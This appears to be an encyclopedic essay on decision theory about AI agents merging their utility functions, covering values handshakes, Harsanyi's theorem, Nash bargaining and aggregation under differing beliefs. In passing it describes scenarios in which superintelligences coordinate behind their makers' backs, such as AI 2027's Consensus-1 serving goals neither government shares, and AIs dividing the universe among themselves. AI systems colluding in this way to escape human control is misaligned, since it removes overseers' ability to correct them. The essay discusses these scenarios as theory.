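# Merging utility functions between agents as an irreversible bargain

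## What it means for two agents to merge their goals

Two agents that want different things can fight, trade, divide the world between them, or merge. In a merger, the original agents, here called the parent agents, give way to one or more agents that all pursue a single goal. The parents agree on this goal beforehand, and it gives some weight to what each of them wanted. The idea belongs to decision theory and bargaining theory. Most people who discuss it are thinking of artificial minds, because a machine could in principle rewrite its own goals or build a successor to specification.

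The standard illustration comes from the blogger Scott Alexander. *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) imagines that humans have built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, whose goal is to convert the universe into paperclips. Aliens in the Andromeda galaxy have built one whose goal is to convert it into thumbtacks. The two AIs meet. If they go to war, the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning and the thumbtack AI a 40% chance.

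Alexander gives four reasons not to fight. Either side might lose and disappear. Both would spend on weapons what they could have spent on paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might come out so weak that some third party finishes it off. And nobody knows what a losing superintelligence could do to thwart its conqueror; Alexander mentions vacuum collapse, a physical process that would destroy the universe. Alexander adds that two such minds might both know who would win before the first shot, which would make the war redundant. (This sits a little awkwardly with the 60–40 odds, but the story only needs the two AIs to agree on a forecast, whatever it is.)

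So each AI replaces its own program with a child superintelligence, designed in advance, that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Alexander calls this a values handshake. The post was published on April Fools' Day as part of a half-joking argument for the existence of God, but the term has remained in use. *Values handshakes*, a topic page on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, repeats Alexander's definition in full.

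The proposal itself is a decade older. In July 2008 the computer engineer Wei Dai posted *trade or merge?* (Dai 2008) to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. The message begins with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because one side knows something the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on more agency costs, the losses that arise when managers and employees pursue their own ends. Two AIs that trade face the same costs as companies, for as long as they keep trading. But they can merge without lasting agency costs by building a third AI with exactly the goals they agreed on, then transferring all their information and assets to it. They have to check the new AI only once, while they build it. Dai thought this easier than verifying what program an existing AI is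 running, and concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent without rivals.

Merging could avoid some of the costs that arise when people with differing values work together. Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) lists these as monitoring and auditing, expensive signals of good faith, and trades that fail because information isn't shared. The costs grow faster than the number of people involved, and Dai thinks this is why companies stop growing at a certain size. However, the 2008 message has no model or estimates, and it relies heavily on that one check. Two AIs that have handed over everything have no means left to correct a mistake, whereas a company that regrets a merger can sell a division or dismiss a manager.

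### The terms of the bargain

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. Staying dry with free hands might rate 10, staying dry while carrying an umbrella 5, and getting wet 0.

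Expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability. If the chance of rain is 60%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it yields 5 whatever the weather, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes it. The gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order. Changing the utilities from 10, 5 and 0 to 8, 4 and 2 preserves their order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, so the agent leaves it at home.

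The zero and the unit, however, are arbitrary. If every number is doubled and increased by seven, the walker still makes the same choices, just as a thermometer can show the same temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. This becomes a problem with two agents, because Alice's 10 and Bob's 10 have no common unit, and nothing in either person's preferences supplies one. Combining the two functions therefore requires choosing weights, the numbers by which to multiply each function before adding them together. The use of a weighted sum rather than some other combination is based on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

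Some philosophers do not accept that a rational agent must maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing view and lists four challenges to it: infinite value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion. Writers on mergers mostly take the theory for granted.

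*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) mentions a couple who buy a domestic robot and must settle what it does when their commands conflict. Suppose the robot works four hours an evening, and one of them wants it to cook while the other wants it to work in the garden. A schedule with an idle hour is wasteful, since either of them could have that hour without taking time from the other. In bargaining terms, the schedules that use all four hours make up the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no party can do better unless another does worse.

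The disagreement point is what each party expects to get without a bargain. For the couple, it might be two separate robots and, in Critch's words, "domestic disputes between domestic robots". For two nations, it might be an arms race between rival AI systems. For Alexander's AIs, it is the war. Suppose the war would destroy a tenth of the universe, and each AI's utility is the fraction of the original universe that ends up as its favourite product. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to the paperclip AI and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 to the thumbtack AI, and neither will accept less than its own figure. The two figures add up to 0.90, so the parties can gain the remaining 0.10 between them by agreeing.

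### Three decision theories

An agent also needs a decision theory, a rule for evaluating its options given its utility function and beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who uses a bad rule to decide whether to study for an exam. The student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether they are going to pass or fail, so they had better not study. The student's goals may be fine, but the rule is bad because it fails to account for the fact that studying makes passing more likely.

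Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would cause. When comparing options, the agent treats as fixed anything its act cannot influence, such as a choice someone else makes in another room.

Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what the agent should expect on learning that it performs the act. A correlation between the act and a good outcome therefore counts in favour of the act, even if the act does nothing to cause the outcome.

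An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it received its present information. A policy is a complete plan of what to do on each possible observation. Dai set out the approach in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*.

Causal and evidential decision theory give different advice in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. In this version, the players are psychological twins who cannot communicate but know they think alike. One twin's cooperation is then strong evidence that the other cooperates too, so evidential decision theory recommends cooperating. Causal decision theory recommends not cooperating, because neither twin's choice affects the other's.

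Theorists use a puzzle called counterfactual mugging to separate updateless agents from causal and evidential ones. In Alexander's version, God tosses a coin and asks you for $5 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, God gives you $1,000,000, but only if God, who is always right, predicted that you would pay on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth half of $1,000,000 minus half of $5, or just under $500,000. After the coin lands heads, paying only loses you $5. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, causal and evidential agents normally refuse once they have seen the coin, while an updateless agent pays.

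### Three forms of merger

The most literal kind of merger is a jointly built successor. The parent agents design a new agent, check that it is the one they agreed on, and give it all their resources. Dai's third AI is an example, and Critch works out the mathematics of a similar case, in which two players commission one machine to act for both. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, gives a fictional example in which an American and a Chinese superintelligence propose that a single successor, Consensus-1, replace them both. Consensus-1 inherits a compromise between the goals of the two AIs, neither of which shares its makers' aims, but the governments believe that it will serve both nations.

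Dai suggested that minds that cannot pool themselves into one, but can modify their own goals, could each keep their own body or hardware and adopt the common utility function. Dai thought the result should be as good as a single successor, provided that somebody, such as a trusted third party, can verify and enforce the change. As groups combine, fewer third parties remain, and when only two blocs are left nobody can referee between them, so the process might stop just short of a singleton. Alexander's handshake combines both arrangements, since the AIs design a successor together and then each overwrites itself with it.

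Agents could also merge their goals without communicating, through what Alexander and others call acausal trade. If two players sit in separate rooms, each with a perfect simulation of the other's brain, each can work out what deal the other would accept and whether the other would stick to it. Alexander extends the idea to superintelligences in different universes. One might spare a small civilisation in its own universe because another makes paperclips out of an uninhabited star in return. Since settling every such exchange separately would be tedious, Alexander argues, they would all do better to adopt one set of values based on the average across the members. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) similarly recommends that all collaborators maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions to get the full gains from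 trade.

Alexander claims that every sane superintelligence would join such a pact, a strong claim given that his post offers no calculation. The members would have to estimate the values of minds they have never met. They also could not inspect one another's programs, so a member's reason for complying is that its own choice is evidence of what similar agents choose. A causal decision theorist in the twins' position would not count that evidence as a reason to comply. Alexander also suggests that strong members, reasoning as in the counterfactual mugging, might give weak members more weight than their strength would earn, because the strong would have wanted the same had they been weak.

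### How a merger differs from a treaty

Alexander's two AIs could instead sign a peace treaty and take half the universe each, but they would give up some of the gains from merging. Suppose the universe holds 100 units of one ore and 100 of another. A unit of the first makes three paperclips or one thumbtack, and a unit of the second makes one paperclip or three thumbtacks. If each AI takes half of both ores and they don't trade, they make 200 paperclips and 200 thumbtacks. A merged agent that gives a paperclip a weight of 0.6 and a thumbtack 0.4 turns all of the first ore into paperclips and all of the second into thumbtacks, making 300 of each. The weights act as a rate of exchange and do not fix the shares of the output, which are equal here. The two AIs could also reach 300 of each by trading ore, but they would again face Dai's transaction costs. Alexander adds that a merged agent presents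 a united front to any third party.

Parties to a treaty, a division of resources or an enforced contract keep their old goals and accept limits on how they pursue them. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) borrows the name Consensus-1 from AI 2027 but uses it for an arrangement of this kind. Three AIs split the universe beyond Earth, with 50% for one, 25% for another, and 25% for the third and its human allies. They design Consensus-1 to enforce the split. The scenario likens this to citizens who submit to a government so that their neighbours cannot rob them. All three AIs keep their original goals, and if the enforcer failed, each would have the same motive to take more as it had at the start. A complete merger would remove that motive, because no agent with the old goals would remain.

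For the same reason, Dai doubts the economist Robin Hanson's hope that AIs will keep the peace among themselves with laws that also protect human property (*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, 2019). AIs that had merged their utility functions would not need laws among themselves.

What an agent gets from a merger therefore depends on how long the merger lasts and when the agent enters it. The 60–40 weights reflect what the two AIs believed about a war on the day they made the deal. A year later, the merged agent may learn that the thumbtack AI would certainly have won, or that the two halves of its goal would each do better apart. The first question is why it would not then undo the bargain. If it would not, the second question is what a parent loses by merging too early. Agents can revise their decision theory, beliefs and values by reflecting on them, so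 a parent that merges before doing so may lock in terms it would have rejected after more thought.

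## Why the shared goal is a weighted sum, and what sets the weights

Two parents could combine their utility functions in many ways. Their successor might maximize the product of the two functions, or always help whichever parent's goal is faring worse. Dai simply used a weighted average, and Alexander's 60–40 mix looks like one too. The usual justification is Harsanyi's theorem, which shows that the shared goal must be a weighted sum under conditions that seem mild at first. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which are what the parents would argue about.

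### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem goes back to Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi wanted to justify the utilitarian practice of adding up people's welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin write in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (2015) that later authors supplied the rigorous proof.

The theorem is about lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so any plan with an uncertain result counts as one. Greaves states three conditions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The first is that every member of the group ranks lotteries as an expected-utility maximiser would. The second is that the group itself (in a merger, the merged agent) does so too. The third, which economists call the Pareto principle, is that the group respects unanimous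 preference: if every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group, and if some member also finds it strictly better, the group does too.

The set-up also assumes that all the members rank the same lotteries, with the same probabilities, so they cannot disagree about how likely anything is. Real parents might well disagree about this, and the theorem as it stands does not cover those who do.

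Given these conditions, the group must rank lotteries by the expected value of a weighted sum. With two members A and B, whose utility functions are u_A and u_B, it maximises

w_A × u_A + w_B × u_B

where both weights are positive.

Economists and philosophers have long disputed whether this supports utilitarianism. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem only describe choices between lotteries and need not measure anybody's welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin offer a formal answer, while Greaves thinks the dispute is largely about what the word "well-being" means. A merger doesn't require settling this, because the parents bargain over what they want. They don't need to know whether a paperclip maximiser, for example, has any welfare.

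### Why the sum appears

Each plan the merged agent could follow is a point on a graph, with A's expected utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. The agent could also toss a fair coin to choose between two plans, which gives the point halfway along the line between their points. A biased coin gives any other point between the two. The region of available points is therefore convex, meaning it has no dents, and its upper-right edge is the Pareto frontier.

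Now pick any point P on the frontier. Everything that both parties would prefer to P lies above it and to its right, in a quadrant with P at the corner. None of that quadrant is available, or P would not be on the frontier. Two convex regions that do not overlap always have a straight line between them. Here the line has to pass through P, and it cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut into the quadrant. So it slopes downwards, or in the extreme case lies flat or stands upright. A line like that has the equation

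w_A × a + w_B × b = constant

where a and b are the two expected utilities and neither weight is negative. Every available point lies on the line or below it. P therefore scores as high on this weighted sum as any plan can.

*A fungibility theorem*, a LessWrong post, gives the general version of this result and points out that Harsanyi starts with a group that already maximises expected utility, while the argument from the line needs only a plan that wastes nothing. Two parents who don't care about the axioms of decision theory, but reject any plan that could be improved for one of them without making the other worse off, would still choose a plan that maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem* uses the same kind of line to prove Harsanyi's own theorem.

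Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive the weighted sum without geometry, using an example in which Ann and Bob each get a piece of fruit. Both like bananas most and coconuts least, so a banana scores 1 and a coconut 0 on each person's scale. On the group's scale, the outcome scores 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. To put numbers on their argument, suppose that Ann rates an apple at 0.6 and Bob rates a strawberry at 0.5, and that the group gives 0.7 to the outcome where Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut, and 0.3 to the reverse. What score should the group give to the outcome where Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry?

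Compare two coin tosses. With one coin, heads brings Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails brings them both coconuts. With the other, heads brings Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails brings Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple with either coin, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Neither cares which coin they use, so the group must be indifferent as well. (A group that wanted Ann and Bob to fare alike would prefer the first coin, and this is one source of the complaint that a weighted sum cannot express fairness.)

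Because the group maximises expected utility, its indifference means that its utility for apple and strawberry together equals its utility for Ann's apple alone plus its utility for Bob's strawberry alone. Ann finds an apple as good as a 60% chance of a banana. When Bob gets a coconut either way, the group must share Ann's preference, so her apple adds 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Bob's strawberry adds 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The group's utility for both together is therefore 0.57, with weights of 0.7 for Ann and 0.3 for Bob.

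### What the theorem leaves open

Those weights mean nothing until we know what 0 and 1 stand for on each person's scale. If Bob's scale ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, his weight would drop to 0.003 and the group would make the same choices. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk remove the weights altogether by choosing scales that already include them. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* reviews the resulting criticism that nobody can separate a member's weight from that member's utility function. Nobody could therefore tell from a merged agent's behaviour that it favours one parent.

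Mononen also shows that the difficulty is specific to expected utility. If a group has a range of possible weights and judges each option by the weighting that makes it look worst, then under fairly general conditions an observer could work out both the weights and the utilities from the group's choices. But such a group violates one of Harsanyi's conditions, so this is little help to parents who want an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

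*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018) notes that the weights might also not be unique. To rule this out, there must be, for each member, a pair of lotteries between which only that member has a preference. Two AIs that both want only paperclips have no such pair. Any weights would do for them, and they would have nothing to bargain over.

Every part of the merged system has to use the same weights, which matters for Dai's arrangement in which each AI keeps its own hardware and adopts the common utility function. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves that the weights must match for agents in distant parts of the universe who cooperate without any contact, provided that their options vary smoothly and their contributions simply add up. Suppose one machine could give up 1 unit of A's utility to produce 2 units of B's, while another could give up 1 unit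 of B's to produce 1 of A's. If the first makes that trade and the second gives up 1.5 units of B's to produce 1.5 of A's, both parties gain half a unit, so the original plan was wasteful. Machines that share one set of weights would make every such swap.

Treutlein recommends choosing a point on the frontier that every party would accept, then deriving the weights from that point. Oesterheld suggested setting the weights first, by scaling each utility function by its variance, which measures how widely it ranges over the possible outcomes. Treutlein rejects this with an example in which player 1 can do a favour that lowers its own utility by 1 and raises player 2's by 3, while player 2 has no favour to offer in return. The two functions have equal variance, so both players get the same weight, and the sum is highest when player 1 does the favour. Player 1 would reject this agreement because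 it would be better off with none.

### The Nash bargain

Suppose A and B divide one unit of a resource. If A gets x, A's utility is √x and B's is √(1−x). The square roots express diminishing returns, because the first quarter of the resource gives an agent a utility of 0.5 and the other three quarters add only another 0.5. The squares of the two utilities always add up to 1, so the Pareto frontier is a quarter of a circle.

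If they fight, A wins with probability 5/7. The winner gets all of the 49% of the resource that survives the war, for a utility of √0.49 = 0.7. War is therefore worth 5/7 × 0.7 = 0.5 to A and 2/7 × 0.7 = 0.2 to B, so the disagreement point is (0.5, 0.2). Any division that gives A between 25% and 96% of the resource is at least as good as war for both of them. Each of these divisions also maximises some weighted sum, so Harsanyi's theorem does not determine which one to use.

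Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that can. A party's gain is its utility from the agreement minus its utility at the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the available point at which the product of the gains is largest. In this case A and B should maximise

(a − 0.5) × (b − 0.2), where a² + b² = 1.

At the best point, a tiny step along the circle must leave the product unchanged. A step that raises a by an amount proportional to b lowers b by an amount proportional to a. The effect on the product is zero when

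a × (a − 0.5) = b × (b − 0.2).

The solution is a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, since 0.8 × 0.3 and 0.6 × 0.4 are both 0.24. A gets 0.8² = 64% of the resource and B gets 36%. The product of the gains is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, compared with about 0.105 for an even split.

The weights come from the line that touches the circle at (0.8, 0.6), which is 0.8a + 0.6b = 1. They are therefore in the ratio 4 to 3, so if they add up to one, A's weight is 4/7 and B's is 3/7. As a check, an agent that maximises (4/7)√x + (3/7)√(1−x) gives A more of the resource until a little more would add the same amount to the sum whether it went to A or B. This happens when 4/√x = 3/√(1−x), which gives x = 0.64 again.

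Nash derived the product from assumptions about what two rational bargainers would accept. They do not settle for a point if another is better for both. If their situations are symmetrical, they gain equally, which Nash takes to express equal bargaining skill. If they would choose a point from a set of options, they still choose it when some of the other options are removed. Since the unit of a utility function is arbitrary, changing it must not affect their choice.

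For the proof, Nash measures each party's utility from the disagreement point and rescales it so that the gain at the product-maximising point is 1. (In the running example, A's new unit is 0.3 and B's is 0.4.) No available point can then have gains totalling more than 2. If one did, the bargainers could move a short way from (1, 1) towards it and get a product above 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1). All the options therefore lie on or below a diagonal line through (1, 1), and Nash encloses them in a large symmetrical square with one side on that line. If the whole square were available, the solution would have to be (1, 1), because it must be symmetrical and waste nothing. Removing the unavailable parts of the square does not change this solution, so (1, 1) also solves the actual problem.

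The diagonal line gives the two parties equal weight in the rescaled units, so in the original units each party's weight is proportional to one divided by its gain. A gains 0.3 and B gains 0.4, so their weights are in the ratio 1/0.3 to 1/0.4, or 4 to 3 as before. On a given pair of scales, the party that gains less has the greater weight.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack own nine small objects between them and have no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack 5, each on an arbitrary scale, so the weights are in the ratio 5 to 12. An agent that assigned each object to maximise five times Bill's utility plus twelve times Jack's would reproduce Nash's allocation. It would give the ball to Jack, although Bill rates it at 2 and Jack at 1, because 12 × 1 is more than 5 × 2.

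The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, an alternative to Nash's that Treutlein also reviews, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Owning the whole resource would be a gain of 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, and equal fractions of these leave A with about 60% of the resource. Another alternative, an asymmetric version of Nash's rule, raises each gain to a power that reflects bargaining strength. Treutlein prefers the symmetric Nash solution, partly because it also emerges from a model in which the parties take turns making offers and each refusal carries a small risk that talks collapse. As that risk approaches zero, their agreement approaches the Nash solution.

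The choice between these rules moves A's share by only about four percentage points here. The disagreement point can matter more. If A could raise its chance of winning from 5/7 to 6/7, the Nash bargain would give it about 73% of the resource, even though no war takes place. So a party that expects to merge has a motive to arm first. Treutlein discusses models in which the parties choose their threats in anticipation of the bargain, and finds that the bargain can then leave a party worse off than if everyone had pursued their own goals.

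### Weights set by the chance of victory

Under Alexander's simpler rule, which sets the weights by the chance of victory, A and B would have weights of 5/7 and 2/7. The merged agent would then make √x 2.5 times as large as √(1−x), so A would get x = 25/29, about 86% of the resource. Both parties still do better than in a war, with utilities of about 0.93 and 0.37, but B keeps only 14% of the resource, compared with 36% under the Nash bargain.

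The odds of victory don't reflect how destructive the war would be. If it would destroy everything, A's military advantage would give it no leverage, and the Nash bargain would be an even split. Weights of 5/7 and 2/7 would still give A 86%.

The effect of a given set of weights also depends on the arbitrary units of the utility functions. If we double all of B's utilities, B's function becomes 2√(1−x). B's preferences are the same, but a merged agent with weights of 5/7 and 2/7 now gives A about 61% of the resource instead of 86%. Under Nash's rule, the weights change to 8/11 and 3/11 and the division stays at 64 to 36. So setting weights in proportion to strength doesn't determine a division unless the scale of the utilities is also specified, and the parents could argue over the scale as much as over the weights.

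### A weight is not a share

In the running example, A has a 71% chance of winning and a weight of 57%, and gets 64% of the resource. As the example of the two ores showed, weights alone do not determine shares. A similar example shows how the shares change with the weights.

Suppose A and B have 50 units of iron and 50 of zinc. Each unit of iron is worth 2 to A and 1 to B, and each unit of zinc is worth 1 to A and 2 to B. If they split both metals evenly, each gets a utility of 25 × 2 + 25 × 1 = 75. Now suppose a merged agent allocates the metals to maximize w times A's utility plus 1 − w times B's. It gives the iron to A when 2w > 1 − w, or w > 1/3, and the zinc to A when w > 2(1 − w), or w > 2/3. When w is between 1/3 and 2/3, A gets all the iron and B gets all the zinc, for a utility of 100 each.

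| Weight on A | Iron goes to | Zinc goes to | Utilities of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | B | B | 0 and 150 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | A | B | 100 and 100 |
| Above 2/3 | A | A | 150 and 0 |

An agent with a weight of 0.65 on A treats the parents exactly as an agent with a weight of 0.35 would, but at 0.7, B gets nothing. A small error in setting or copying the weights could therefore have no effect on B or leave it with nothing, depending on the intended weights.

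A weighted sum can easily leave one party with nothing. The utilities of Alexander's AIs are again fractions of the universe, so with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, any piece of matter adds more to the sum as paperclips than as thumbtacks, and the merged agent makes no thumbtacks. The thumbtack AI expected 0.36 from a war, so it would turn the merger down. For both products to get made, the 60–40 mix has to describe shares of the output, or the weights have to apply to utility functions with diminishing returns.

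### When no weights will do

*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, September 2008), published two months after Dai proposed mergers, describes a case in which a weighted sum cannot satisfy both parents. One AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its product, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, but they have a reason to cooperate because both would fail if they fought a ruinous war or each converted half the universe.

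Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI build a third AI that maximises the sum of their utilities. It can aim for 60% paperclips or 60% staples, and it will choose whichever is more likely to work, even if the difference is tiny. If paperclips have a 95% chance of success and staples 94%, then with equal weights the new AI chooses paperclips and the staple AI gets nothing. If the two AIs raise the weight on staples a little, the paperclip AI gets nothing instead. The AI that stands to lose knows this in advance and refuses to merge. According to Dai, it should agree only if the merger gives its own goal close to a 50% chance.

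An expected-utility maximiser never ranks a coin toss between two outcomes above both of them, because the value of the toss lies somewhere between theirs. A merged agent of this kind would therefore have no reason to prefer the toss, even though each parent would rather have it than see the other's goal win outright. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational AI and still agree to merge into an "irrational" one. Dai thought that standard decision theory was made for individuals and may be inadequate for agents that represent groups.

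The standard reply is to hold the lottery before the merger. The two AIs toss a coin that both trust, then build a successor that maximises only the winner's utility function. The paperclip AI now has a 47.5% chance of success and the staple AI 47%. If a war would have given each a 40% chance, both should accept. The parents do all the randomising, so the successor is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. They can also adjust the odds of the coin toss if one of them is stronger.

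cousin it, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, generalises the reply. Where the Pareto frontier is curved, the parents can select their point by fixing the weights. Where it is flat, a whole stretch of points maximises the same weighted sum, and the parents need coin flips to decide which agent to become.

In the metals example, suppose A would win a war with probability 5/6, and the war would leave four fifths of both metals for the winner. War is then worth 100 to A and 20 to B. The Nash bargain is (120, 60), with gains of 20 and 40, so A's weight should be 2/3. But at that weight the merged agent is indifferent to who gets the zinc, so it could give B all of it or none. The parents can avoid this by choosing the weight at random. If A's weight has a 60% chance of being 0.6 and a 40% chance of being 0.7, A expects 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 150 = 120 and B expects 0.6 × 100 = 60. For Alexander's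 AIs, with the whole universe to divide, the Nash bargain is 0.59 and 0.41. They could reach it with a 59% chance of creating a pure paperclip maximiser and a 41% chance of creating a pure thumbtack maximiser.

Nash had already allowed for such agreements in the 1950 paper, where he remarks that a fair bargain might let chance decide who ends up gaining. The frontier's convexity depends on allowing these lotteries, so the proof that every efficient bargain maximises a weighted sum already assumed them.

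A lottery is wasteful where the frontier curves. If the parents in the running example tossed a fair coin for the whole resource, each would expect a utility of 0.5, whereas sharing it equally would give each about 0.71. So the parents should draw lots only when fixed weights cannot pick out the point they want, which will seldom happen if their goals have diminishing returns.

The reply does concede to Dai that no single set of weights describes what the paperclip and staple AIs agreed to before the toss, since any weighted sum would rank the toss no higher than the better of its two outcomes. The weighted sum describes only the agent built after the toss. The toss therefore has to come before the merger. If the parents first built an agent with equal weights and asked it to toss a coin, it would compare 95% with 94% and make paperclips without tossing the coin. But when the toss comes first,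 the loser is then about to hand everything it owns to a successor with no interest in its goal, so it will want to back out if it still can.

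## What happens when the parties hold different beliefs

Tossing a coin before the merger works for the paperclip and staple AIs because both trust the coin. Parent AIs that disagree about probabilities have a harder problem, which Dai raised in the same September 2008 message. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. According to a plaque, they can try to open it the next day for $1 per combination. Each AI values the contents at 3 utils (units of utility) and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% confident in its own guess at the combination, but their guesses differ because they have different priors, the probabilities an agent assigns before seeing any evidence.

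If the two agents stay separate, each pays for a try, because it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 utils, which is more than 2. If they merge into an agent that averages their beliefs, that agent gives each combination a probability of 0.45. A try is then worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 utils, which is less than 2, so the merged agent keeps its money. Both agents can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

The example only works if each AI wants the contents for itself. If both just wanted the safe open, each would think the other's dollar wasted. Two dollars are worth 4 utils elsewhere and the contents only 3, so both would welcome a merged agent that left the safe alone. But when each wants the contents for itself, the averaged agent disappoints both. Reweighting their utility functions doesn't help, because a try is still worth less than the dollar it costs. Giving one parent's beliefs much more weight would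 make only that parent's try worthwhile.

### Why no single set of beliefs will do

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone shares the same probabilities. *Consistent Bayesian aggregation* (Mongin 1995) drops this assumption. Suppose that a group and its members each maximise expected utility using their own probabilities. If the group must respect every unanimous strict preference, then under some technical conditions it must take either its probabilities or its utility function from a single member. If it must also side with any member who has a preference when the others are indifferent, it cannot meet both requirements unless the members have identical probabilities or identical utilities.

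Suppose A and B both want a machine, and each gets a utility of 1 from having it and 0 otherwise. A thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.8, and B thinks it is 0.2. The rain plan gives A the machine if it rains and B the machine if it stays dry. Each sees a 0.8 chance of getting it, so both prefer this plan to a fair coin toss.

Suppose the merged agent puts a weight of 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B, and gives rain a probability of 0.6. It scores the rain plan at 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 and the coin toss at 0.5, so it agrees with its parents. If A's prize is instead a spare part worth only 0.5 to A, both parents still prefer the rain plan, for the same reasons. But the merged agent scores the rain plan at 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.34 and the coin toss at 0.35, so it chooses the coin toss against both parents' preference.

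Giving the merged agent different weights or probabilities would not solve the problem. The agent prefers the rain plan only if it values A's prize more and expects rain, or values B's prize more and expects dry weather. In either case, we can shrink the prize it values more until it values the other one more. The agent then no longer prefers the rain plan, but both parents still do. Only an agent that gives one parent no weight avoids this.

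### Spurious unanimity

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, blames the Pareto principle. In Mongin's example, a poor country with old traditions could have a bridge to a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Half the people expect and hope that the bridge will sweep away the old way of life. The other half love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience and change nothing else. Everyone wants the bridge, but for reasons that contradict each other. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives an outside observer no reason to build the bridge.

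*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen considering a duel. Each rates winning at 1, no duel at 0, and dying at −5, so he prefers to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. Both are at least 85% sure of winning, so both want to fight. But whoever wins, their utilities add up to −4, compared with 0 if they don't duel, so a merged agent that weighted them equally would call off the duel whatever it believed about their marksmanship.

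Gilboa and colleagues propose that a group should respect its members' unanimous preferences only about options whose probabilities they all agree on. They prove that the group's utility function and its probabilities are then each a weighted sum of its members'. Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, mention the objection that arithmetic averages of beliefs fit badly with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. A geometric average avoids this problem.

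However, Dai's AIs turned down an agent with averaged beliefs. Mongin and Gilboa et al. ask what an observer should decide for a society, whereas the parents in a merger are deciding whether to sign. A parent that expects 2.7 on its own has no reason to accept 2 just because its agreement with the other parent is spurious.

Different beliefs can also rule out a merger that would otherwise be easy. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives an example of spurious unanimity in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident of winning. Suppose Alexander's two AIs each gave themselves an 80% chance of victory in a war that would destroy a tenth of the universe. Each would value the war at 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the universe. These shares add up to 1.44, so no division of a single universe could satisfy both. They might still agree to a bet that gives the whole universe to the winner of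 a simulated war. If both trusted the simulation, each would expect 0.8 of the universe, which is more than the 0.72 they would expect from fighting.

### Critch's theorem

Critch keeps the Pareto principle and gives up the single set of beliefs. In the 2017 paper, two players commission a machine that runs for a fixed number of steps. At each step it receives an observation and then acts, following a policy the players chose in advance. Each player has a utility function over the whole course of events and their own probabilities for how the world will respond and what the machine will observe. The players know each other's beliefs and still disagree. The machine can choose at random between whole policies before it starts.

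Each policy then has two scores: A's expected utility according to A's beliefs, and B's according to B's. Because the machine can randomise, the available pairs of scores form a convex region, and the same straight-line argument that produced the weighted sum applies. A policy is Pareto optimal exactly when, for some weights, it maximises

w_A × E_A[u_A] + w_B × E_B[u_B]

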